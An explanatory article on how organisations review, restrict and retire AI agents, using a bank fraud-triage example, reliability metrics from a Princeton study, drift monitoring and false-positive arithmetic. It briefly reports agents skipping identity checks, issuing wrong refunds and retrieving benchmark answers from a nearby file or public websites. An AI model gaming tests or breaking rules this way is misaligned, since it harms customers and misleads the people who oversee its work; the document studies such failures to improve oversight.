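# How organisations review, restrict and retire unreliable AI agents

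## What is being reviewed when an AI agent underperforms?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. A chatbot returns text for its user to act on, whereas an agent can look up a customer's record, change it, write to the customer and, if given the means, move the customer's money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major new agentic features in 2024 and 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found agents in use in 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

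When an AI agent repeatedly fails in the same way or takes unauthorised actions, the organisation may hold a formal review, a documented inquiry into the agent's failures that ends in a decision by a named person or body. Before weighing any evidence, the reviewers have to settle what they are reviewing, and the vendor's product name is a poor guide to this.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to triage fraud alerts. The bank's monitoring system flags far more payments as suspicious than its analysts can study closely, and most turn out to be harmless. For each alert, the agent opens the case, fetches the customer's transaction history, checks both against the bank's written guidance on fraud patterns, and drafts a short explanation with a recommendation to close the alert or send it to an investigator. An analyst then makes the decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in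 Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents, describes a similar agent that handles alerts for suspected money laundering. That agent may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but it may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report with a regulator.

Such an agent is built around a model, usually a large language model that the bank rents from a developer. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models of this sort. The model only produces output. Surrounding software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, gives it the case, carries out the actions specified in that output, and sets limits such as how long it may reason and when it must wait for a person. Standing instructions specify which alerts to take, what the bank counts as a warning sign, and when to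 pass a case on. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a search of the transaction database or a command that adds a note to a case.

The tools reach the bank's systems with credentials, the keys and account permissions that determine what the agent can actually do. The instructions may forbid it to close a case, but a mistaken model can still do so if its credentials allow it. Memory holds whatever the agent carries from one step or case to the next, including its own earlier reasoning. Finally, the agent has an owner. In AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, each agent has a named subject-matter expert who answers for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement.

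### Why the deployment is the thing to review

These parts and the environment they run in make up a deployment, meaning one agent as it runs in one organisation. Hsu and colleagues use the deployment as their unit of analysis, rather than the vendor, product or model. They also specify the time each description of a deployment refers to, because configurations change.

They argue that risk depends on how the organisation has set the agent up. Suppose the fraud agent mistakes a real theft for a harmless payment. If it has read-only credentials, it makes a bad recommendation, which an analyst may catch. If its credentials let it close cases, the same mistake removes the alert from the queue, and perhaps nobody looks at it again. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed design their agents around this difference. One team's agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and writes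 bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system.

An agent with read-only access can still expose the confidential records it sees. Reviewers also can't assume that the access rules match the agent's actual permissions. A bank's policy may specify read-only access while the credential in use has write permission, and Hsu and colleagues want the documentation to show such conflicts openly.

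Faults can also lie outside the model altogether. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, complained that its answers had become worse. The company's own account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
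- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had stood idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction that capped the length of replies. Wider testing then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

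The faults were in a setting, the handling of memory and the instructions. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no decline, so testing the model alone would probably not have revealed the faults. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce it in its own use and tests.

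In the opposite case, the model changes while the organisation leaves everything else alone. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that their instructions, software and tests had come to fit one model's behaviour, so a newer and more capable model could break a working agent. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. A long record can therefore lose most of its value for a review in a day. If the fraud agent has handled 50,000 alerts well and the vendor then replaces the model, those results come from a deployment that no longer exists. They still show that the tools and permissions worked, but they are little evidence of the new model's judgement. In a worked example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank stops relying on its evidence for a payments agent when the model version changes, until it has retested the agent. They leave open how much retesting a given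 change requires.

Reviewing one deployment at a time can miss faults in the parts that deployments share. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Agents inside a single company can have even more in common. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. On such a platform, a permission template that grants too much access would put the same fault into every agent built from it, and the file on any one agent might not reveal the fault. Reviewers who trace a failure to a shared part therefore have to find out which other agents use it.

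### Lifecycle states, and what can happen to an agent in trouble

AWS lists five states for AI agents and recommends that every agent have a documented state at all times, with explicit criteria and approvals for moving from one state to the next.

| State | Meaning in AWS's guidance | The fraud agent in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Under construction, with no production traffic | Works through old alerts that analysts have already decided |
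| Pilot | Limited production use, with closer monitoring and a check on costs | Handles a small share of live alerts |
| Production | Full use under standard procedures | Handles every alert within its remit |
| Deprecated | Awaiting removal, with no new integrations | Still works, but no other team may build on it |
| Decommissioned | Out of service, with its resources cleaned up | Has no credentials and receives no alerts |

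A registry records each agent's state, owner and capabilities, and the systems that depend on it. AWS suggests reviewing the whole registry every quarter to find agents to remove.

The AWS scheme describes an agent's planned lifecycle and has no state for an agent whose conduct is in question. For emergencies, AWS recommends a separate switch that revokes the agent's permissions and halts it at once. A review also needs to distinguish between restriction, suspension and retirement. Restriction means removing some of an agent's permissions or autonomy while it stays in use. For example, the bank might let the fraud agent go on drafting explanations but stop it from recommending closure. Suspension means stopping the agent until the organisation decides whether to return it to production, move it back to a pilot or never run it again. Retirement permanently ends the deployment, including its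 access, its stored data and its place in other processes, and corresponds to the last state in AWS's list.

Model retirement, in which a developer withdraws an AI model that many deployments may depend on, is different from retiring an agent. The bank can retire its fraud agent while the underlying model continues to serve thousands of other customers. A developer can also withdraw the model used by an agent that has never caused problems. The bank must then either give up the agent or move it to another model, with the resulting loss of evidence.

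### An employee with a file, or software under change control

People who write about managing agents borrow organisations' existing procedures from different departments. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* borrows from personnel management. It describes Asymbl, a company with about 170 human staff and 200 agents, which writes job descriptions and performance targets for its agents. Every week, its salespeople read the emails of a sales agent, nicknamed Teddy, line by line. When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the failed session, looks for the pattern behind it and edits the script that governs how the agent acts. Salesforce sells the platform on which Asymbl built Teddy, so the article is partly marketing. Its account of the routine is concrete and useful, but its figures for financial return come from Asymbl, and the article includes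 no independent check on them.

The other version comes from IT departments. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault, head of agentic services at the technology-services company Concentrix, treats shutting down an agent as a form of change management, the way companies change software without breaking what depends on it. He lists the usual measures, which are rollback plans prepared in advance, audit trails and monitoring of dependencies. He was talking about shutdown, but the same measures are useful for any change to an agent, including a new instruction or a narrower permission.

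The employee comparison is useful at the start of a review. A job description records which alerts the fraud agent handles and what good handling looks like, and without that record nobody can show that the agent underperforms. A personnel file of dated errors, feedback and remedies lets a later reviewer see whether a fault came back after a repair. Evidence from outside Asymbl also supports regular reading by people who know the work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, human checking was the most common evaluation method, used for 74% of the 31 deployed systems whose developers answered that question. Their interviews suggest this is because work such as customer support and compliance calls for expert judgement that simple automated rules do not capture.

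Comparing an agent to a human employee becomes misleading when the agent's workload is scaled up. Asymbl's chief executive, Brandon Metcalf, told Salesforce that if he needed ten Teddys, he would increase the capacity of the existing one rather than build nine more. Ten human sales representatives have different weaknesses, so an odd result from one stands out against the others. One agent handling ten times the volume repeats its error ten times as often, and there are no colleagues' results to compare with its own.

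An employee's record is also informative because people change slowly, but an organisation can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the same name and job description. Even Asymbl's equivalent of an improvement plan is an edit to a script, and the record from before the edit describes a slightly different deployment.

A warning or dismissal puts pressure on an employee, who can also explain and answer for what happened. An agent cannot compensate a customer or account for itself to a regulator, but calling agents "digital workers" makes it easy to blame the agent alone. People chose the fraud agent's instructions and approved its credentials. A review that examines only the agent's output will miss those decisions, which is one reason to include the owner among the parts under review.

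Change control handles shared faults and sudden replacement better, because it tracks versions and what depends on them. But it relies heavily on tests before release to reveal what a change will do, and those tests can miss faults. The memory bug at Anthropic got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing. A fraud-detection agent can also start to fail when its owner has changed nothing, because criminals have changed their methods, and a log of software changes would not show that cause. Reviewers therefore need the change log to establish which deployment produced which results, and something like a personnel file to judge whether the results were good enough.

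### How much is known about actual practice

Most published material is advice, much of it from companies that sell agents or tools for controlling them. Few organisations have published accounts of what their agent did wrong and what they decided. Anthropic's account is one of the more detailed, but it comes from a developer repairing its own product and does not cover the harder decision the bank would face, whether to take work away from an agent it had bought. Developers disclose little that would help outsiders. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in for the 30 agents they studied, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

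Surveys give a rough picture of how prepared organisations are. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 information technology and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. For *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Clear documentation of what their agents are for was reported by 59%, and reviews of permissions by 68%, but only 21% had a formal decommissioning process and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents that they had not known about and so could not have reviewed. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release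 (2026).

Sinch, a company with a commercial interest in customer messaging, reports in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of organisations with a live customer-communications agent had at some time rolled one back or shut one down because of a governance failure. The most common reason was a leak of personal or customer data, at 31%. The survey covered 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries in January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Sinch, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026).

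The sample is large, but the question combined rollbacks, which may last an afternoon, with permanent shutdowns, and asked only whether either had ever happened, so the answers cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per agent or a retirement rate. Among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, 81% reported a rollback or shutdown. Sinch suggests that better monitoring lets these organisations see more failures. It is just as possible that some of them built their guardrails after a failure, and the published figures cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

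The best independent evidence is the study by Pan and colleagues, who carried out 20 case studies and analysed survey responses on 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. They found that organisations gave agents little autonomy. Of the systems for which developers gave a figure, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and stronger models have since replaced those in use then. Because the study was designed to learn from successful deployments, it also mostly excludes agents that an organisation had tried, reviewed and removed, which are the cases that would show how organisations review an agent and decide against it.

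## How is an agent's reliability measured?

The bank could test its fraud agent on 1,000 old alerts that analysts have already decided, and count how often its recommendation matches theirs. If it matches on 900, its success rate is 90%, but two agents with that rate can differ a great deal. One might fail on the same 100 alerts every time, most of them involving foreign-currency transfers, and the bank could send all alerts about such transfers straight to an analyst. The other might fail on a different 100 alerts each time it ran, so no sorting rule would catch its mistakes. The success rate also treats sending a harmless payment for investigation and letting a real theft through as equal errors.

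When a test allows an agent several attempts at a task, the score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@5 above 99.9% and a pass^5 of about 33%. A developer exploring what an agent can do may care more about pass@5, but a bank needs to know pass^5 because it has to treat like cases alike.

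Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this definition does not transfer directly to AI agents, because there is no agreement on whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by breaking a rule, and no one can list in advance the tasks and conditions it will meet. They therefore propose twelve metrics of agent behaviour that testers can compute now, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that the researchers found repeatedly in the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries.

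### Consistency

To measure consistency, testers give the agent the same task several times under identical conditions. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent passes a given task, then

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if the agent passes all five runs or fails all five, because the result never varies. A task passed in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one passed in three of five scores 0.04. Since consistent failure also scores 1, the metric only makes sense next to the success rate. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that succeeds on 66.5% scores 0.69.

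The first version of the paper used a different formula, which gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Four passes out of five therefore scored the same as an even split, and scores from that version are not comparable with the current ones. With only five runs, the current formula gives slightly inflated scores. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

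Two further metrics compare the agent's steps, which the researchers call its trajectory. One checks whether the agent uses the same mix of actions in each run. The other checks whether it takes them in the same order, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. If the fraud agent reads the customer's history before the bank's guidance in one run and after it in the next, the mix is the same but the order differs. The difference may be harmless, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out both metrics when variety is part of the agent's purpose, as it is for a brainstorming tool.

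Resource consistency, the fourth metric, measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. In the paper's example, an agent answers the same data-analysis request with 3 tool calls in one run, and with 47 tool calls and 50 times as much text in another. Both answers may be right, but the owner cannot budget for the work.

### Robustness

Robustness tests change something that should not affect the result. Testers divide the success rate after the change by the original rate and cap the score at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

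- Fault robustness covers technical trouble such as timeouts, server errors and garbled responses from a tool.
- Environment robustness covers harmless changes of format, for example when a database returns its fields in a new order or writes dates differently.
- Prompt robustness covers rewording. A travel agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" should also manage "Friday AM".

Each ratio compares two averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. An agent could fail ten tasks it used to pass, pass ten it used to fail, and still score 1.

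### Predictability

An agent that fails on some tasks is easier to work with if its owner can tell which ones. Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They chose this method because most users of commercial models cannot inspect a model's internal workings and so have no other way to measure its confidence.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. Testers sort the tasks into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and success rate, and weight each gap by the group's share of all tasks:

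Calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of tasks × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose the bank tests 100 alerts. On 60 of them the agent's average confidence is 0.9 and it is right 70% of the time. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the weighted gap is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, and the calibration score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

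Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. To decide which recommendations to check, an analyst needs an agent with good discrimination as well as good calibration. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every alert, and is right on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the analyst find the errors.

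The Brier score, the last of the three, combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result of each task, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules it works under and how bad the violations are. Two metrics cover this:

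Compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

Harm severity = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task contains several violations, only the worst counts. Compliance falls even when a violation does no damage. In one of the researchers' examples, an airline's agent skips the identity check because a caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, but someone who had guessed the reference could have got through the same way.

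The researchers combine the two metrics by multiplying how often violations occur by how severe they are:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate hard limit, because an agent can break rules in many cases and still have a safety score high enough to raise its average. For example, an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99 on safety, but over 50,000 alerts it would break a rule in 1,000 cases. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score to about 0.85.

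The combined safety score can hide rare but severe violations. An agent that breaks a rule in only 1% of tasks, but always with the highest severity, still scores 0.99. A reviewer needs to see both how often the agent breaks rules and how severely, and probably the individual cases too.

### What the Princeton experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. It scores the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

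Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typing errors and abbreviations. In separate runs, the team changed data formats or injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. GPT-4o also read the run records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

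The tracker gives these lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Trajectory consistency, order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
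| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The researchers' main conclusion is that over two years of new models, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so they vary more from run to run.

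The narrow spread in overall reliability comes partly from how the team calculated the average. Robustness makes up a third of it, and every agent scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, which left little room for improvement. The fault test seems mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, which implies that only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault. High scores therefore show that agents can cope with occasional faults, but they are weak evidence of how agents would handle a long outage.

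Discrimination matters more to an organisation that wants people to check only the doubtful cases. The most accurate agent on the tracker had an accuracy of 80.0% but a discrimination score of only 0.54. If the bank used such an agent's confidence to pick out alerts for an analyst, it would do little better than choosing at random. Most models on τ-bench also discriminated little better than chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, so an agent's average confidence can now be about right even if its confidence in a particular case is uninformative.

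On τ-bench the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the tracker nine of the 15 agents have a harm-severity score below 0.5, which means that their average violation was worse than "medium". The weights are also open to dispute, because GPT-4o is instructed to rate an exposure of personal data as high severity, between 6 and 8 out of 10, but the scoring then converts anything from 5.5 to 8 into a medium violation. A bank that adopted the metric would have to set its own weights.

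Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team tested only one scaffold on each, so a bank's own deployment of one of the 15 models might score quite differently. The AI judge makes mistakes, and the team has not yet checked its verdicts against human ones. The team also did not test deliberate attacks, and setting randomness to zero may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

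Some of the team's problems would also affect a bank testing its own agent. The researchers found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file next to the task and from public websites, and had to block both routes before the final runs. On τ-bench, faulty answer keys caused correct, confident answers to be counted as failures, which made agents look overconfident. The bank's old alerts have the same weaknesses, because analysts sometimes decide wrongly and their decisions may still be in the case file that the agent opens.

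### Would a more capable agent make these measures unnecessary?

Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use with suitable safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues accept that agents would become reliable if models improved to perfect accuracy, because an agent that always succeeded would always give the same result and could truthfully report complete confidence. But they point out that agents are still well short of that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve.

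In Princeton University's tracker, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable, but accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. The six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability. However, an agent that succeeds on 49.9% of tasks has an outcome-consistency score of 0.67, while one that succeeds on 50.3% scores 0.55. Near the top of the tracker, an agent that succeeds on 66.5% of tasks has the same overall reliability, 0.84, as one that succeeds on 79.1%.

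τ-bench counts a task as a success when the final database is correct, so it does not measure whether the agent followed the rules. An agent could skip every identity check, leave every booking in the right state and score 100%. Any test that checks only results has this limit, however capable agents become.

### How errors add up over many steps

A success rate for single steps can also overstate how reliably an agent completes whole tasks. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, a position paper on software engineering, explains that if a task needs *n* steps, and each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step it completes 82% of such tasks, and to complete 95% it would need about 99.7% per step. Most of the agents that Pan and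 colleagues surveyed were limited to ten steps, but even over ten steps, 95% per step gives a success rate of only about 60%.

The calculation assumes the steps are independent, which is rarely true. Alenezi treats the result as an upper bound, since one error can lead to others, but the true figure can also be higher. Suppose all the fraud agent's errors fall on the same 5% of unusually messy alerts. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but 95% of alerts now pass through all 20 steps without an error. An agent that detects and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the calculated figure. The bank should therefore measure success over whole alerts, and use the figures for single steps to find where runs go wrong.

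### Silent decay after launch

Before launch, testers choose the tasks, know the right answers and can repeat a task as often as they like. A live agent usually handles each case once, the mix of cases changes, and the organisation may learn the right answer late or never.

SaaStr, a media and events company for the software industry, runs almost 30 agents and has described how one of them deteriorated. Staff read everything the agent wrote when it was new, but they stopped checking because it performed well and had no direct link to revenue. About four months before SaaStr wrote its account, the agent began to take in less new data, and two months later its intake fell to a fraction of the old level. It went on producing plausible answers, and no alert or error message appeared.

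SaaStr's staff noticed the problem only when they logged in after months away and the agent seemed to lack information about recent SaaStr articles and events. A bug in the vendor's platform had caused it. The vendor did not know anything was wrong until SaaStr reported the problem, and fixed it the same day. This account comes from one company, which does not name the agent or give figures for how many answers were out of date. Still, it is a first-hand report of a failure that most organisations would have no reason to publish.

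Repeated-run testing could easily have missed this fault. Asked the same question five times, a stale agent can give the same outdated answer five times and score 1 for outcome consistency. SaaStr says that the agent's confidence scores did not fall either. Even a check of its accuracy would have found nothing if the questions had dated from before the decline. SaaStr suggests three checks that it thinks would have caught the fault:

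- compare the amount of data the agent takes in each day with its normal level, and make a person investigate any large drop
- regularly ask it questions about recent events to which staff already know the answers
- review the supply of data at fixed intervals, even when the agent's output looks fine

These remedies were devised in hindsight, and SaaStr gives no results from using them. The daily comparison looks the most useful for this kind of fault, because data intake fell well before anyone noticed a change in the answers.

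Drift is a gradual change in an agent's performance or in the conditions it works under. Alenezi distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. If customers start using a new payment app, the fraud agent sees unfamiliar transactions, which is data drift. If criminals adopt a pattern of small payments that used to be innocent, the correct recommendation for the same alert changes, which is concept drift. The bank can detect data drift by comparing this month's alerts with last month's, but to detect concept drift it has to know which recommendations were wrong.

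*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that this knowledge is often missing. The study, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from industry, universities and government. It collects experts' views of the difficulties but doesn't measure how common each one is. Correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. At the bank, an analyst who accepts a recommendation to close an alert ends the inquiry. The bank's records then show a success even if there was a theft, which the bank may discover only if the customer complains.

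Workshop participants also asked whether organisations had established a performance baseline, and how large a departure from it should trigger a review. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether an agent that seems slightly worse has changed. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single odd answer is little evidence of decline. Some declines only show up over a long period, so organisations need to keep detailed logs for longer. Those logs may be scattered across several systems. In SaaStr's case, the bug was in the vendor's platform and the outdated answers were in SaaStr's own work, and neither company had anything that connected the two.

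Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals. The test cases determine what these repeated tests can detect. If the bank reruns the same old alerts every month, it can detect a change in the agent, such as the effect of a new model version, but not a new type of fraud, because the old alerts contain no examples of it. To detect new types of fraud, analysts have to work through a sample of recent alerts, including some that the agent recommended closing, and reach their own decisions before they see the agent's.

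## How many errors or false alarms show that an agent is failing?

After analysts review a sample of alerts, the bank can count the fraud agent's errors, but that number alone does not show whether the agent is failing. Five hundred false alarms in a month could be good or bad, depending on how many alerts the agent handled, how many of those were real thefts, and how many thefts it missed.

### The alert-triage calculation

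Suppose the bank's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts in a month, of which 100 are real thefts. The base rate, the share of alerts that are real thefts, is 1%. The agent recommends investigating 90 of the 100 thefts, so its detection rate is 90%. It also recommends investigating 495 of the 9,900 harmless alerts, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Only 90 of the 585 alerts it flags are real thefts, so its precision is about 15%.

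The bank could instruct the agent to flag an alert only on stronger evidence. In this example, the stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Thefts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Thefts missed | 10 | 40 |
| Precision | 15% | 38% |
| Alerts judged correctly | 95.0% | 98.6% |

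The stricter setting looks better on every line except the two about thefts, and it misses four times as many thefts. An agent that recommended closing every alert would have no false alarms and would be right 99% of the time.

To choose between the settings, the bank has to estimate the cost of each kind of error. The stricter setting produces 396 fewer false alarms but misses 30 more thefts, so it avoids about 13 false alarms for each extra missed theft. If a false alarm costs $40 of an investigator's time, the stricter setting saves money only if the average missed theft costs less than about $530.

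That calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but people who see too many of them stop responding to alerts and can then miss real problems. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one US health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a sepsis-prediction model in 2023. It attributes the figure to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors.

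Reviewers should also check what a reported "false-positive rate" means. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for security alerts, cites rates approaching 99%, apparently meaning the share of alerts that turn out to be false. By that definition, the bank's agent has a rate of 85%, although it wrongly flags only 5% of harmless alerts.

### How the base rate changes precision

Precision depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*:

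Precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A vendor's test result can therefore be a misleading guide to how an agent will perform in use. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that Amazon Web Services built to investigate security alerts. The agent detected 97.1% of real incidents and wrongly flagged 26.6% of harmless ones. About 60% of the test cases were real, so its precision was about 84%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but the bank's 1% base rate, it would flag 97 thefts and more than 2,600 harmless alerts, for a precision below 4%.

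The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. It makes predictions and takes no actions, but staff must sort real alerts from false ones, as people overseeing an agent do. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's second version over 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system, precision (the share of flagged cases that were sepsis) was between 13% and 26%.

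The health system with the lowest false-positive rate did not have the highest precision. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, and its precision was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, it flagged 12% of such patients, but its precision was 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that works in one organisation may work badly in the next.

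The result also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, examined 31,951 hospital stays. The model's precision was 14.5% when each stay counted as one case, or six false alerts for each true one, but about 4% when each prediction did, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The fraud agent could have the same problem if several alerts concern one stolen card. Reviewers need to know whether the bank counts alerts, customers or thefts before they compare this month's figure with last month's.

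### Finding the cases the agent missed

An investigator discovers a false alarm by opening the case and finding nothing wrong, but missed thefts usually stay hidden. To find them, people have to re-check a random sample of the alerts that the bank closed on the agent's recommendation.

*AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a published procedure for security teams, recommends small random checks every day and a weekly review of particular alert types. Analysts record the agent's decision, their own, the reason for any reversal and any information the agent lacked. The organisation then tracks how often analysts reverse the agent's closures. The document gives no results from using the procedure.

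Small samples are weak evidence when misses are rare. At the original setting, the bank closes 9,415 alerts, and 10 of them are thefts. If analysts re-check 300 closures, there is a 73% chance that they find no thefts. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 1% of closures are thefts, which could still mean 94 missed thefts, more than the agent caught. To show that the agent missed no more than 20, the analysts would need to re-check about 1,400 closures and find no thefts.

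The bank can find more mistakes with the same effort if it concentrates on closures that are more likely to be wrong. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues ran five agent designs on 1,247 recorded security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents often treated a search that returned nothing as a sign that the alert was harmless. When all their searches came back empty, 18% of the alerts they closed were attacks. If the bank found a similar pattern, it could re-check a larger share of those closures than of the others, then weight each group's results by its size to estimate the total number of missed attacks.

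The bank can also put cases with known answers into the queue. If it plants 100 alerts based on old, confirmed thefts and the agent flags 90, the agent's detection rate for such thefts is probably between 82% and 95%. This takes far less work than 1,400 re-checks, but it only tests the agent on kinds of theft the bank already knows about.

Because Tsegai and colleagues knew which alerts were attacks, they could count every miss. The best of the five designs missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Another design sent only 8.5% of all alerts to analysts, which would look efficient on a workload report, but it missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. They then built a system that uses separate agents to challenge and judge each proposed decision and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

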